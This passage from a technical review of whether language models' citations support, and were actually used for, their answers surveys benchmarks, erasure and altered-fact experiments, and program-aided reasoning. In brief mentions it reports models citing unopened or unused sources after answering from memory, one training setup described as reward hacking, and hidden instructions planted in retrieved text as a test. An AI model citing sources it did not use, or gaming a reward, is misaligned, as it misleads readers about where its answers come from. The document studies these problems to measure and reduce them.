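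Many newer evaluations use a general language model as the judge, but these judges also make mistakes. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that judges of legal citations accepted pages that were on the right topic but didn't support the claim, and invented reasons why they did. They also failed to check whether quoted words were on the page. A stricter prompt addressed these errors and raised the share of bad citations caught (recall) by 9.7 to 27.8 percentage points on difficult cases in one dataset. Judges can do well on narrower tasks. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the judge saw only a claim and its quotes, and it agreed with two human annotators about as closely as they agreed with each other. Even a perfect judge would establish only that the source supports the claim, and the source may be wrong or out of date.

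### How often current citations hold up

In the 2023 ALCE tests, citations from ChatGPT and GPT-4 fully supported only about half of the sentences on ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. In early 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news.

The links that models cite now mostly work and lead to relevant pages, but those pages still often fail to support the claims. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write research reports with web access, then opened the links and had a judge compare each claim with the cited page. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 76.8%, and GPT-5.4 reached 47.7%. The test is strict because a citation at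 the end of a passage has to support all the uncited sentences before it, and uncertain cases count as failures.

More searching made the models' claims less likely to be supported. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained valid and relevant, so the models were still finding suitable pages but reporting their contents less accurately.

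Other benchmarks give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another, based on real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% on citation quality. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that the cited sources do not support about one in nine claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results.

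Part of the spread comes from where the evaluator looks for support. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and found that the citation right after a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time. Many of the other claims had support in another cited page or in a search result that the answer never cited. Those uncited results supported 14–53% of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in anything the search returned, and these scored lowest for factual accuracy. A reader who checks only the nearest citation will therefore miss the evidence the system found for many claims.

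The same thing happens when models quote. In the clinical tests of *Verifiable by Construction*, a judge also checked whether each model's quotes had left out evidence from the guideline sections the model had read.

| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Claims the quotes fully support | Including evidence left unquoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
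| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In most failures, the model's claim included details that its quote didn't. Claude Opus 5, for instance, advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" and quoted a sentence that gives the dose and the purpose but not when to start. Quotes that outright contradicted the claim were very rare. Telling the models that quotes must support every point of a claim helped most of them, but didn't eliminate the failures. The questions came from the guidelines, so results could be worse when the sources don't contain the answer.

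Checking claims one at a time can also miss a conclusion that is too strong for the evidence as a whole. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. In one of their examples, a report concludes that generating images from discrete tokens looks more promising than an approach built around Stable Diffusion, an established image model. One cited paper reports that its token model beat a Stable Diffusion model in human ratings but scored lower on an automatic benchmark. The report's conclusion ignores the benchmark result.

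To measure smoothing, they have one agent search all the cited documents for evidence that supports a conclusion and another search for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They regard conclusions that score 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of research questions, 25–27% of conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 45–54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research.

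Singha Roy and colleagues attribute part of the problem to models citing pages they haven't opened. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited, but it was among the systems that smoothed least, so citing unopened pages can't explain most of the difference between systems.

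## Whether the model used the source it cites

A language model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its parametric memory. Suppose a retrieval system has also given it a document that reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the answer cites that document. The citation would pass any test of whether the document supports the answer. But the model may have produced "Berlin" from memory and then cited a document that happened to match.

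Wallat and colleagues use this example to separate citation support from citation faithfulness. They call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. When a model answers from memory and then attaches a fitting source, which they call post-rationalization, the citation meets only the first two conditions. Such a model might even cite a document that reads "Berlin has the best night-life" because the word "Berlin" appears there. A reader can catch that mistake by opening the document, but when the document supports the answer, the text looks the same whether or not the model used it.

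For a fact this simple, it hardly matters whether the model used the source it cites. Wallat and colleagues are more concerned about law and medicine, where documents are hard to interpret and readers may trust an answer because it seems to come from a reliable document.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. After the model had answered a question, they took a short phrase that it had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document, and ran the model again. A bare phrase isn't evidence for anything, so they counted it as post-rationalization if the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

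This happened 57% of the time when the altered document was relevant but the first answer hadn't cited it. The rate was 55% for documents the first answer had cited for something else, and 12% for random documents. The experiment had no control to show how often the model would have cited these documents anyway.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with such a control. Their main test has three steps.

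1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program picks the four consecutive words with the most characters from one sentence and appends them to a passage that the answer didn't cite. The passage that the sentence did cite stays in the input.
3. The model answers again. The program finds the sentence that best matches the original one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

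The control uses the same input without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

In this test the second term is 0 by construction. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model always picks the most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage for that sentence.

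The control matters more in a variant where the first answer already cited the altered passage for another sentence. If the program counts a citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer, the rate is 100% with nothing planted and 79–90% with the words planted, so planting them lowered the rate. Without the control, the 79–90% would look like widespread post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan also object to counting only the answers in which the planted phrase reappears, as Wallat and colleagues did, because the four words reappeared in 60–74% of answers even when nobody had planted them.

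These are the results of the main test:

| Questions | Source of the passages | Citations that moved | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan can't say why the last rate is so low, but the result shows that a figure from one set of questions doesn't describe a model in general.

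In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

The moved citation suggests that the model chose its source by matching words. The answer itself could still have come from the article both times, or from memory. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more innocent explanation. Once the planted words are in a passage, the model could be citing it because it was instructed to answer from the passages. They haven't checked by hand how often this happens. A citation that doesn't move may also be unfaithful, because the model may have answered from memory and then found the right passage by matching words.

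Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citing and answering can be separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed whether the model cited the document. One important signal came from the name "Uganda" appearing in both the document and the question. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

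In the same study, a 20% boost to the components that favour citing restored over 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. The study covers one small model and mostly single-fact questions, but it shows how a model could add a citation without checking what its answer relied on.

### Removing the cited passage

Removing the source tests more directly whether the model used it. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two scores, in which *C* is the retrieved text, *E* is the cited sentences and *r* is the statement that cites them. The question and the earlier part of the answer stay the same for both scores.

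drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C \ E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

These are comprehensiveness and sufficiency in log probabilities, with the sign of sufficiency reversed so that a high value is good for both. Adding them cancels the middle term:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C \ E)

These scores judge a citation that the model has already proposed. Finding the influential sentences from scratch is harder, because removing them one at a time takes a separate run for each sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, get by with fewer runs:

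1. Split the retrieved text into sentences.
2. Keep each sentence with probability 0.5 and delete the rest.
3. Compute the probability *p* that the model would write the original statement from what remains.
4. Repeat with new random deletions, 32 times in the cheapest setting.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from which sentences were present. A penalty on the weights, known as LASSO, sets most of them to zero.

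With v_i equal to 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if not, the formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight w_i is the score for sentence *i*. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences because only two of them had much influence on the statement. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of influential sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. The 32 runs take about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer once, although they can run in parallel.

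Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and summarization with two small models. They measured how far the statement's probability fell when they removed the top-scoring sentences, and ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients and single-sentence removal. In another test, they knew what caused the model's answer because they had hidden instructions in the retrieved text that controlled it. ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time.

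SelfCite uses erasure to choose citations. For each statement in a finished answer, the model proposes ten citations, and a program keeps the one with the highest reward without changing the statement's wording. Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the chosen citations to its original ones, so that it could produce better citations without the extra sampling. The table shows citation F1, which combines recall and precision, on a benchmark of long documents.

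| System | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model (LongCite-8B) | 73.8 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Trained on the chosen citations | 77.9 |
| Trained, then best of ten | 79.1 |

GPT-4o judged these citations by whether the cited text supports the statement. The gains therefore show that erasure helps find supporting sentences, but not how much more faithful the citations became.

Training on the reward could also teach the model to cite more text instead of better text, because the chosen citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals. When Chuang and colleagues didn't correct for this, the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, fell from 64.1 to 60.5. They fixed the problem by padding the shorter original citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer separated good examples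 from bad ones.

### Memory and duplicate sources

As with rationale spans, erasing a source has little effect if the model can get the same information elsewhere. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that when several sources contain the same fact, the answer may change only if all of them are erased, which a linear formula can't represent. They also note that a source that fully supports the statement can get a low score if the model learned the fact in training.

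A low score may be correct in the second case, since the model may have ignored the source. But the model may also have taken the answer from the source even though it could have answered without it, and the erasure test gives the same result either way.

Suppose someone asks the shop's chatbot, "Do I pay for shipping on three $18 shirts to a mainland address?" The system retrieves the delivery terms, a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ) and a page on delivery times. The terms and the FAQ both state that mainland orders over $50 ship free. The chatbot answers "no" and cites the terms. With invented numbers, the tests might give these results:

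| What the model reads | Probability of "no" |
|---|---|
| All three pages | 0.95 |
| FAQ and delivery times, without the terms | 0.94 |
| Terms only | 0.94 |
| Delivery times only | 0.80 |
| All three, with $60 in the terms | 0.90 |
| All three, with $60 in the FAQ | 0.10 |
| All three, with $60 in both | 0.04 |
| All three, with a different delivery time | 0.95 |

Removing the terms hardly changes the probability of the answer because the FAQ gives the same rule. The SelfCite reward for citing the terms is log 0.94 − log 0.94 = 0. Removing both pages lowers the probability only to 0.80, perhaps because many shops in the training data ship free. Someone with only these results might conclude that the model answered mostly from memory.

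Altering the pages gives a different result. The shirts cost $54, so a threshold of $60 reverses the correct answer. When both pages state $60, the model stops answering "no", which means it was using the stated rule rather than memory. Changing the figure only in the FAQ lowers the probability of "no" by 0.85, while changing it only in the terms lowers it by 0.05. A control change to the delivery time has no effect. The answer therefore depended mainly on the FAQ, so citing the terms is unfaithful even though they fully support the answer. The experimenter should also swap the order of the pages, in case the model follows whichever comes last.

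Sun and colleagues applied the same principle by giving models two conflicting passages at once, one placing Newport County in Ankara and the other in Calgary. In long inputs, explanations made by erasing one word at a time tended to favour the later passage, and attention-based explanations tended to favour the earlier one, whichever passage the model had used.

### Altering facts on a larger scale

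*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) automates the altered-fact test. A program finds a date or other number that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaces it with a false value in every passage, and reruns the model. If the model gives the false value, its answer came from the passages, and if it repeats the original value, the answer came from memory.

On ASQA, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) gave 1.2% of its answers from memory, and the largest (14 billion) gave 13.3%. Llama-3.1-8B gave 15.7%. The two smallest models often left out citations, but the others cited a source for 89–100% of the claims they made from memory. For example, when the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered that it began in 1037 and cited two of those passages. In other cases it repeated absurd claims from the passages, such as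 that the first iPhone was released in 1967.

The rate depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the program moved dates by 2–5 years, 8.2% for 18–40 years and 16.3% for 120–200 years. A model may reject an implausible date even though it would have taken the true date from the same passage. The test therefore partly measures resistance to false information, and the smallest changes give the best estimate of reliance on memory.

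Larger models may also detect the manipulation. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value but also stated the one it had memorized and flagged the source as apparently wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. The leading models are far larger than any in this study, so they might flag the source more often.

A small oversight also distorted the results, because the first version of the program changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage about the "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the real year in its title, so a model that read the year there appeared to have answered from memory. Correcting this cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B appeared to do so from 18.7% to 8.2%. The estimates are still much lower than those of Wallat and colleagues, but this test measures where the answer came from, while theirs measures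 whether words planted in a passage attract a citation.

Abbas and colleagues could use the altered facts to grade other methods, because those facts show which answers came from memory. The score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Mean score over six models |
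|---|---|
| Compare predictions with and without the passages, at the disputed number | 0.79 |
| The same comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.61 |
| Check whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B. This is consistent with its success with hidden instructions, because those have a large effect that nothing else in the input duplicates. In this test, the model could often draw on its memory as well as the passage.

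Support checking seems to have scored low because the small checkers used here missed the changed numbers. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the low score to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written, but in this test the passages contradicted the claims made from memory, so a good checker should have caught them. In ordinary use, where memory and passage usually agree, even a perfect support checker couldn't show which one the model had used.

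The best method has a similar weakness, because it mostly detects whether the model can answer without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet its answers followed the altered passages for 191 of them. When Abbas and colleagues used the method to flag suspicious citations, fewer than half of the flags were correct in every model and setting. For now, running the model again on altered text is much more reliable than spotting unfaithful citations from a single answer.

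### Rewarding the use of evidence

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the final answer is correct. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this also makes citations more faithful. They compared three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model all three started from.

None of the agents did detectably better than this base model. Across the four sets of questions, their attributable rates differed from its rates by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant difference was in R-Search's rate on RAGTruth, which was 3.0 points worse. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so a small improvement remains possible. The agents had also learned to run their own searches, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages. Still, the result is unsurprising, since their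 rewards didn't depend on which passage they cited.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, add rewards for the steps between search and answer. Their method, VERITAS, builds on Search-R1, which alternates between written reasoning and searches before it answers. They measure three links in this process:

- whether the reasoning before a search explains the need for it;
- whether the reasoning after a search uses the retrieved text;
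- whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning.

The agents already did well on the first, so training rewards only the other two, along with correctness:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × (reasoning uses the retrieved text) + 0.02 × (answer appears in the reasoning)

A 14-billion-parameter model judges whether the reasoning uses the retrieved text. Xu and colleagues trained it on 24,000 verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 examples. For the last reward term, a program checks whether the answer appears word for word in the reasoning. The two extra rewards start only after the agent's first pass through the training data. When these rewards applied from the beginning, the agent scored higher on faithfulness but answered fewer questions correctly, which Xu and colleagues regard as a form of reward hacking.

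Averaged over seven question sets, the score for using retrieved text rose from 0.608 to 0.693, the score for answers that follow from the reasoning rose from 0.808 to 0.870, and accuracy rose slightly. The first gain may be inflated because the same small judge supplied the reward and scored the result.

Both measures compare pieces of text, so they can't show that the agent needed the evidence. An agent that could answer without retrieval could still summarize a retrieved passage, give the same answer and receive the full reward. The method by Liu, Zhang and colleagues described earlier, which makes a model list its documents before reasoning, has the same limitation.

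Khan and Bhuyan propose a training reward based on an experiment. A program would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage, rerun the model and lower its reward if the citation moved. They haven't yet trained a model this way. The penalty would discourage choosing citations by simple word matching, but a model might also learn to recognize planted words, especially if they always come at the end of a passage.

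Altering facts in the source would allow a more direct reward, since the model would have to change its answer to match. But this would also reward a model for repeating false claims, such as that the first iPhone came out in 1967. It might be better to reward answers like those Qwen2.5-14B sometimes produced, which give the source's claim and add that the model recalls something different.

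## Answers computed by a program the model writes

A model that reads a document before answering can still answer from memory. Another design therefore has the model translate the question into code in a language such as Python. An interpreter, the software that runs the code, then computes the answer, and it has no memorized facts about the world to draw on.

### The shipping question as a program

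For Dana's question, a model might write:

```
customer = "Dana"
threshold = 50
shirts = 3
price = 18
mainland = True
total = shirts * price
free = total > threshold and mainland
answer = "no" if free else "yes"
```

A reader can run this program by hand. The first five lines store facts from the question. The sixth multiplies 3 by 18 and stores 54. The seventh checks that 54 is more than 50 and that the address is on the mainland. Both are true, so `free` is true and the last line sets the answer to "no".

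In the notation used earlier, *z* is the question, *x* is now the program and *y* is the answer:

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · [y = run(x)]

The bracket equals 1 if *y* is the output of running *x*, and 0 otherwise. The question doesn't appear in it, so the program is a bottleneck. This bottleneck is stricter than one made of rationale spans, because a trained predictor can ignore its span or answer from parametric memory, which an interpreter can't do.

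### How the design developed, 2015 to 2023

The idea is older than large language models. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, used it to answer questions about images. A grammar parser turned each question into a layout of small neural networks, or modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the system ran five of them:

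1. Two modules marked the red shapes and the circles on separate heat maps.
2. A third shifted the circle map upwards.
3. A fourth kept the area where the two maps overlapped.
4. A fifth decided whether anything was left, and answered yes or no.

On artificial images of shapes, this approach beat competing systems by up to 25 percentage points. The layout shows which steps the system took, but each step is still a neural network. The system also combined the modules' output with the prediction of another network that read only the question. That network could guess that a bear is brown when the image was poor, which improved accuracy but meant the answer didn't always depend on the modules. Later systems learned to produce the layouts through reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Visual question answering* (2025).

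In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) replaced the modules with ordinary Python. Their prompt contained a few worked examples, each with a question and a program but no final answer, so that the model would leave the calculation to the interpreter. *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), introduced much the same method at about the same time. It also let programs call a library that solves equations, and extended the tests to financial data.

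The table compares both methods with chain of thought. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school maths problems, and FinQA contains questions about financial data. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with one number in each question replaced by a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex was OpenAI's model for writing code.

| Method | Questions | Model | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | GSM8K | Codex | 65.6% | 72.0% |
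| PAL | GSM-Hard | Codex | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Program of Thoughts | FinQA | Codex | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| Program of Thoughts | FinQA | GPT-4 | 58.2% | 74.0% |
| Program of Thoughts | SVAMP | GPT-4 | 97.0% | 97.4% |

Most of the benefit came from running the code. When Codex wrote Python but had to predict the output instead of running the program, it scored only 23.2% on GSM8K. In the last row, a stronger model gains little on easy problems because it rarely gets the arithmetic wrong. These models are obsolete, and the accuracy gains may be smaller today, but a program is still easier to check than reasoning written in prose.

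*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) made faithfulness an explicit goal and applied the design to more kinds of problem. The model writes Python code, code in the logic language Datalog, or input for a planning program, depending on the task. The paper reports higher accuracy than chain of thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks, with relative gains of 6.3% on maths, 3.4% on planning, 5.5% on questions that combine several facts, and 21.4% on working out how people are related.

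### What the guarantee leaves open

If the system runs the code it displays and returns the output unchanged, the reader can inspect the code that produced the answer. In the BEAVER tests described earlier, by contrast, a model could draft safe code in its reasoning and then submit something else.

The guarantee doesn't cover why the model wrote that code. The line `threshold = 50` might come from Dana's question or from the many shops in the training data that use the same figure. The model might also have settled on "no" first and then written a program that outputs it, which would be post-rationalization in code. A program can also run successfully with the wrong facts in it. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers to questions about financial tables and text. In 47%, the program had stored the wrong values, in 33% its logic was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. A program can also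 run correctly but misrepresent the question, a risk that *HyperLogic* (2026), a logic benchmark, acknowledges for its own computed answers.

Comments are another weak point, because the interpreter skips them. The line `price = 18  # after a 10% discount` runs the same whether or not there was a discount. Variable names can mislead in the same way. If the sixth line were `total = price`, the program would compare the price of one shirt with the threshold, although the name `total` suggests the price of the whole order.

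Names and comments do, however, affect what the model writes. When Chen and colleagues replaced meaningful names in their prompts with *a*, *b* and *c*, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. Gao, Madaan and colleagues found that adding comments to code with meaningless names raised accuracy from 59.0% to 69.0%. A comment can therefore influence the lines the model writes after it, although it has no effect when the program runs.

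Some programs contain the answer as a constant:

```
shirts = 3
price = 18
total = shirts * price  # 54, over the $50 limit
answer = "no"           # so shipping is free
```

A program can run and give the right answer even when the model has worked out that answer in the comments and the interpreter has contributed nothing to it. Chen and colleagues noticed that models given no worked examples sometimes reasoned in comments instead of code. They made the "#" character less likely during generation, which greatly improved accuracy.

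Often the model writes part of the decision into the program as constants, and the interpreter computes the rest. One of PAL's examples asks how many vegetables are in a list that also includes chairs and fridges. The program stores two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, a cabbage and two onions, and the interpreter adds them to get 7. The model has already decided which items are vegetables. One task in *MuSR* (2023), a benchmark of reasoning about stories, is to assign people to jobs. The program starts with numbers for each person's skill and for how well each pair works together, and the interpreter again only adds. Writing such judgements as numbers makes them easy to find and dispute, but running the program doesn't test them.

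A program can also call a language model while it runs. Chen and colleagues mention Binder, which writes "soft" database queries that can use a language model for parts ordinary query code can't express. For Dana, the fifth line might become `mainland = ask_model("Is Inverness on the mainland?")`. The answer then depends on both the code and the model's reply, and the reply needs its own explanation. A system that allows such calls should at least record each reply, so someone can change it and rerun the rest.

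The model may also have to derive the final answer from the program's output, in which case the interpreter guarantees the output but not the answer. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a program calculates that two trains will meet after 2.05 hours. The question asks for a clock time, so the system gives the result back to the model, which has to work out that 2.05 hours after 11:00 is 13:03 and choose the matching option.

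### Changing lines of the program

Erasure works at two levels in this design. An experimenter can change the program and run it again, or change the question and have the model write a new program. Changing lines of Dana's first program gives these results:

| Change | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | no |
| `shirts = 2` | 36 | yes |
| `price = 16` | 48 | yes |
| `threshold = 60` | 54 | yes |
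| `mainland = False` | 54 | yes |
| `customer = "Maria"` | 54 | no |
| Delete the `customer` line | 54 | no |

The `customer` line is dead code, so it can't affect the answer. All the other facts matter. These results are exact, unlike those from deleting words or documents, where a model's confidence can drop just because the input looks unusual. A program like this one also gives the same output every time, so one run per change is enough.

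The experimenter still has to choose the changes carefully. Deleting `shirts = 3` stops the program with an error because a later line uses the value. This shows that the program refers to the number of shirts, but not that the number affects the answer. Changing the value to 4 makes the total $72, and the answer is still "no". The test is informative only when the new value should change the answer, as 2 should.

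In the version with the fixed answer, changing `shirts` to 2 or deleting the first three lines has no effect, because only the last line determines the result. The vegetable program would pass this kind of test, since deleting the cabbage lowers the count to 6. Changing lines shows which values the result depends on, but not whether the model had good reasons for them.

### Changing a fact in the question

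The second test includes the model. The experimenter changes one fact, asks for a new program without showing the old one, and runs it. For Dana, a model that reads the question properly should produce these changes:

| Change to the question | Change to the program | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two shirts instead of three | `shirts = 2` | yes |
| Free shipping over $60 instead of $50 | `threshold = 60` | yes |
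| An island address | `mainland = False` | yes |
| Maria instead of Dana | `customer = "Maria"` | no |

The model may write a different program each time, so this test needs repeated runs, with the change of name as a control.

A program can pass one test and fail the other. If the model still writes `threshold = 50` when the question gives $60, changing that line would change the answer, but its value didn't come from the question. The reverse can happen with the fixed-answer program. Given two shirts, the model might write `answer = "yes"`. That answer responds to the question, but the model calculated it internally, where the reader can't see it, instead of in the program.

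GSM-Hard is a large-scale version of the second test, because each question differs from the original by one number. If the model changed only the matching constant in its program, PAL's accuracy should have stayed the same. It fell from 72.0% to 61.2%, so the new number must sometimes have affected the rest of the program, though a seven-digit number can also make a simple story hard to interpret. Accuracy fell much further with chain of thought, mainly because of arithmetic errors. In 16 of the 25 cases that Gao, Madaan and colleagues examined, the written reasoning was nearly the same for both versions of the question.

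A capable model could decide on each answer first, write a program to match, and still pass both tests, so the tests can't establish which came first. But the answer would still follow from the code, so someone who checks the code is checking a complete derivation of the answer, even if the model reached it differently.

### Recovering the answer without the question

Written reasoning can be tested in a similar way if a second system carries out the steps. In *TRUE* (Yang, 2026), a model writes its reasoning as a series of operations, which are given to a separate executor that never sees the problem. The executor uses GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to interpret the steps, and it uses calculators and other fixed tools to carry them out. In Dana's case, the executor might receive "multiply 3 shirts by $18; if the total is over $50 and the address is on the mainland, shipping is free; the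 address is on the mainland". If it can work out that she doesn't pay for shipping, the steps are sufficient.

A real program is automatically sufficient in this sense, because its interpreter never receives the question either. TRUE's definition also bars the steps from including intermediate results or the final answer, since the executor could copy them. In the experiments, however, Yang uses the output of ordinary prompts such as chain of thought as the steps, so some of them may have included answers.

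TRUE counts an explanation as trustworthy if the executor reaches the correct answer, whatever the model itself answered. Dana's shipping is free, so there are four possible outcomes:

| Model's answer | Executor's answer | TRUE's verdict | Executor and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | Trustworthy | Agree |
| Free | Pays | Not trustworthy | Disagree |
| Pays | Free | Trustworthy | Disagree |
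| Pays | Pays | Not trustworthy | Agree |

For faithfulness, the last column matters more. Suppose the model compares the price of one shirt with the threshold, explains that it did so, and concludes that Dana pays. The executor follows those steps and gets the same wrong answer. The explanation may be faithful, and it would help someone find the mistake, but TRUE rejects it because the answer is wrong. If the model instead answers "pays" but its steps lead to "free", TRUE accepts an explanation that doesn't lead to the model's answer. A test of faithfulness should compare the executor's answer with the model's.

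Yang also reports how often the executor recovers the answer when the model was right. In those cases the model's answer is the correct one, so this figure measures agreement between the executor and the model, though only for correct answers. The table includes two fairly recent models, but neither is among today's strongest. Each row covers 200 questions. MATH contains competition problems, BBH is a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks, and HotpotQA requires facts from several documents.

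| Model | Questions | Model correct | Executor correct | Model's correct answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | MATH | 97.0% | 93.0% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | BBH | 80.5% | 77.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | MATH | 98.5% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | BBH | 89.5% | 86.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 32.0% | 14.5% | 42.2% |

When the executor can't recover a correct answer, the reasoning may be unfaithful, as Yang interprets it, or the steps may leave out facts that the executor needs. For example, "Multiply the number of shirts by the price" accurately describes the method, but someone who hasn't seen the order can't calculate the answer from it. Missing facts could also explain why a prompt that asks for a plan first did so badly on BBH. GPT-4o-mini answered 70.0% of the questions correctly with that prompt, but the executor recovered only 45.7% of those answers.

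There is clearer evidence of a mismatch when the model answers wrongly but the executor reaches the right answer from the model's own steps. This happened on 16 of the 65 BBH questions that GPT-4.1-nano answered wrongly. Unless the executor guessed the answer or repaired the steps, the model's answer didn't follow from its explanation. Even when the model and executor agree, the test shows only that the steps are enough to produce the answer, not that the model used them.

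### Questions that need common sense

Programs suit problems with definite quantities and rules. Chen and colleagues doubted that their method would be the best choice for common-sense questions. *FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?" It's hard to write a program for this question without first deciding the answer.

Translation can also omit facts that a person would take for granted. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a problem in which anyone who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. A logic solver can't conclude that Harry gained knowledge unless the translation also includes the facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. A partial remedy, described in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), is to translate the question several times and take the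 most common answer, but this won't help if every translation omits the same fact.

FLARE keeps the code but drops the interpreter. The model writes a plan and a program in the logic language Prolog, then writes out what it thinks would happen if the program ran, and finally answers. Arakelyan and colleagues compared this with Lyu and colleagues' method and with chain of thought. These are their results for GPT-3.5:

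| Questions | Program run by a solver | Chain of thought | Run simulated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 75.8% | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| School maths (ASDiv) | 81.7% | 75.8% | 85.4% |
| Dates | 73.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% |
| Family relations | 12.1% | 4.3% | 49.8% |
| General knowledge, yes or no (StrategyQA) | 51.5% | 51.7% | 65.5% |
| Is this sports sentence plausible? | 52.3% | 95.8% | 85.6% |

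Running a program worked reasonably well for maths and dates. On the sports questions, such as whether Lionel Messi could be called for icing, it did little better than chance, while chain of thought got nearly all of them right. The answer depends on two facts, that icing is an offence in ice hockey and that Messi plays football, and once the model has written them down there is almost nothing left to compute.

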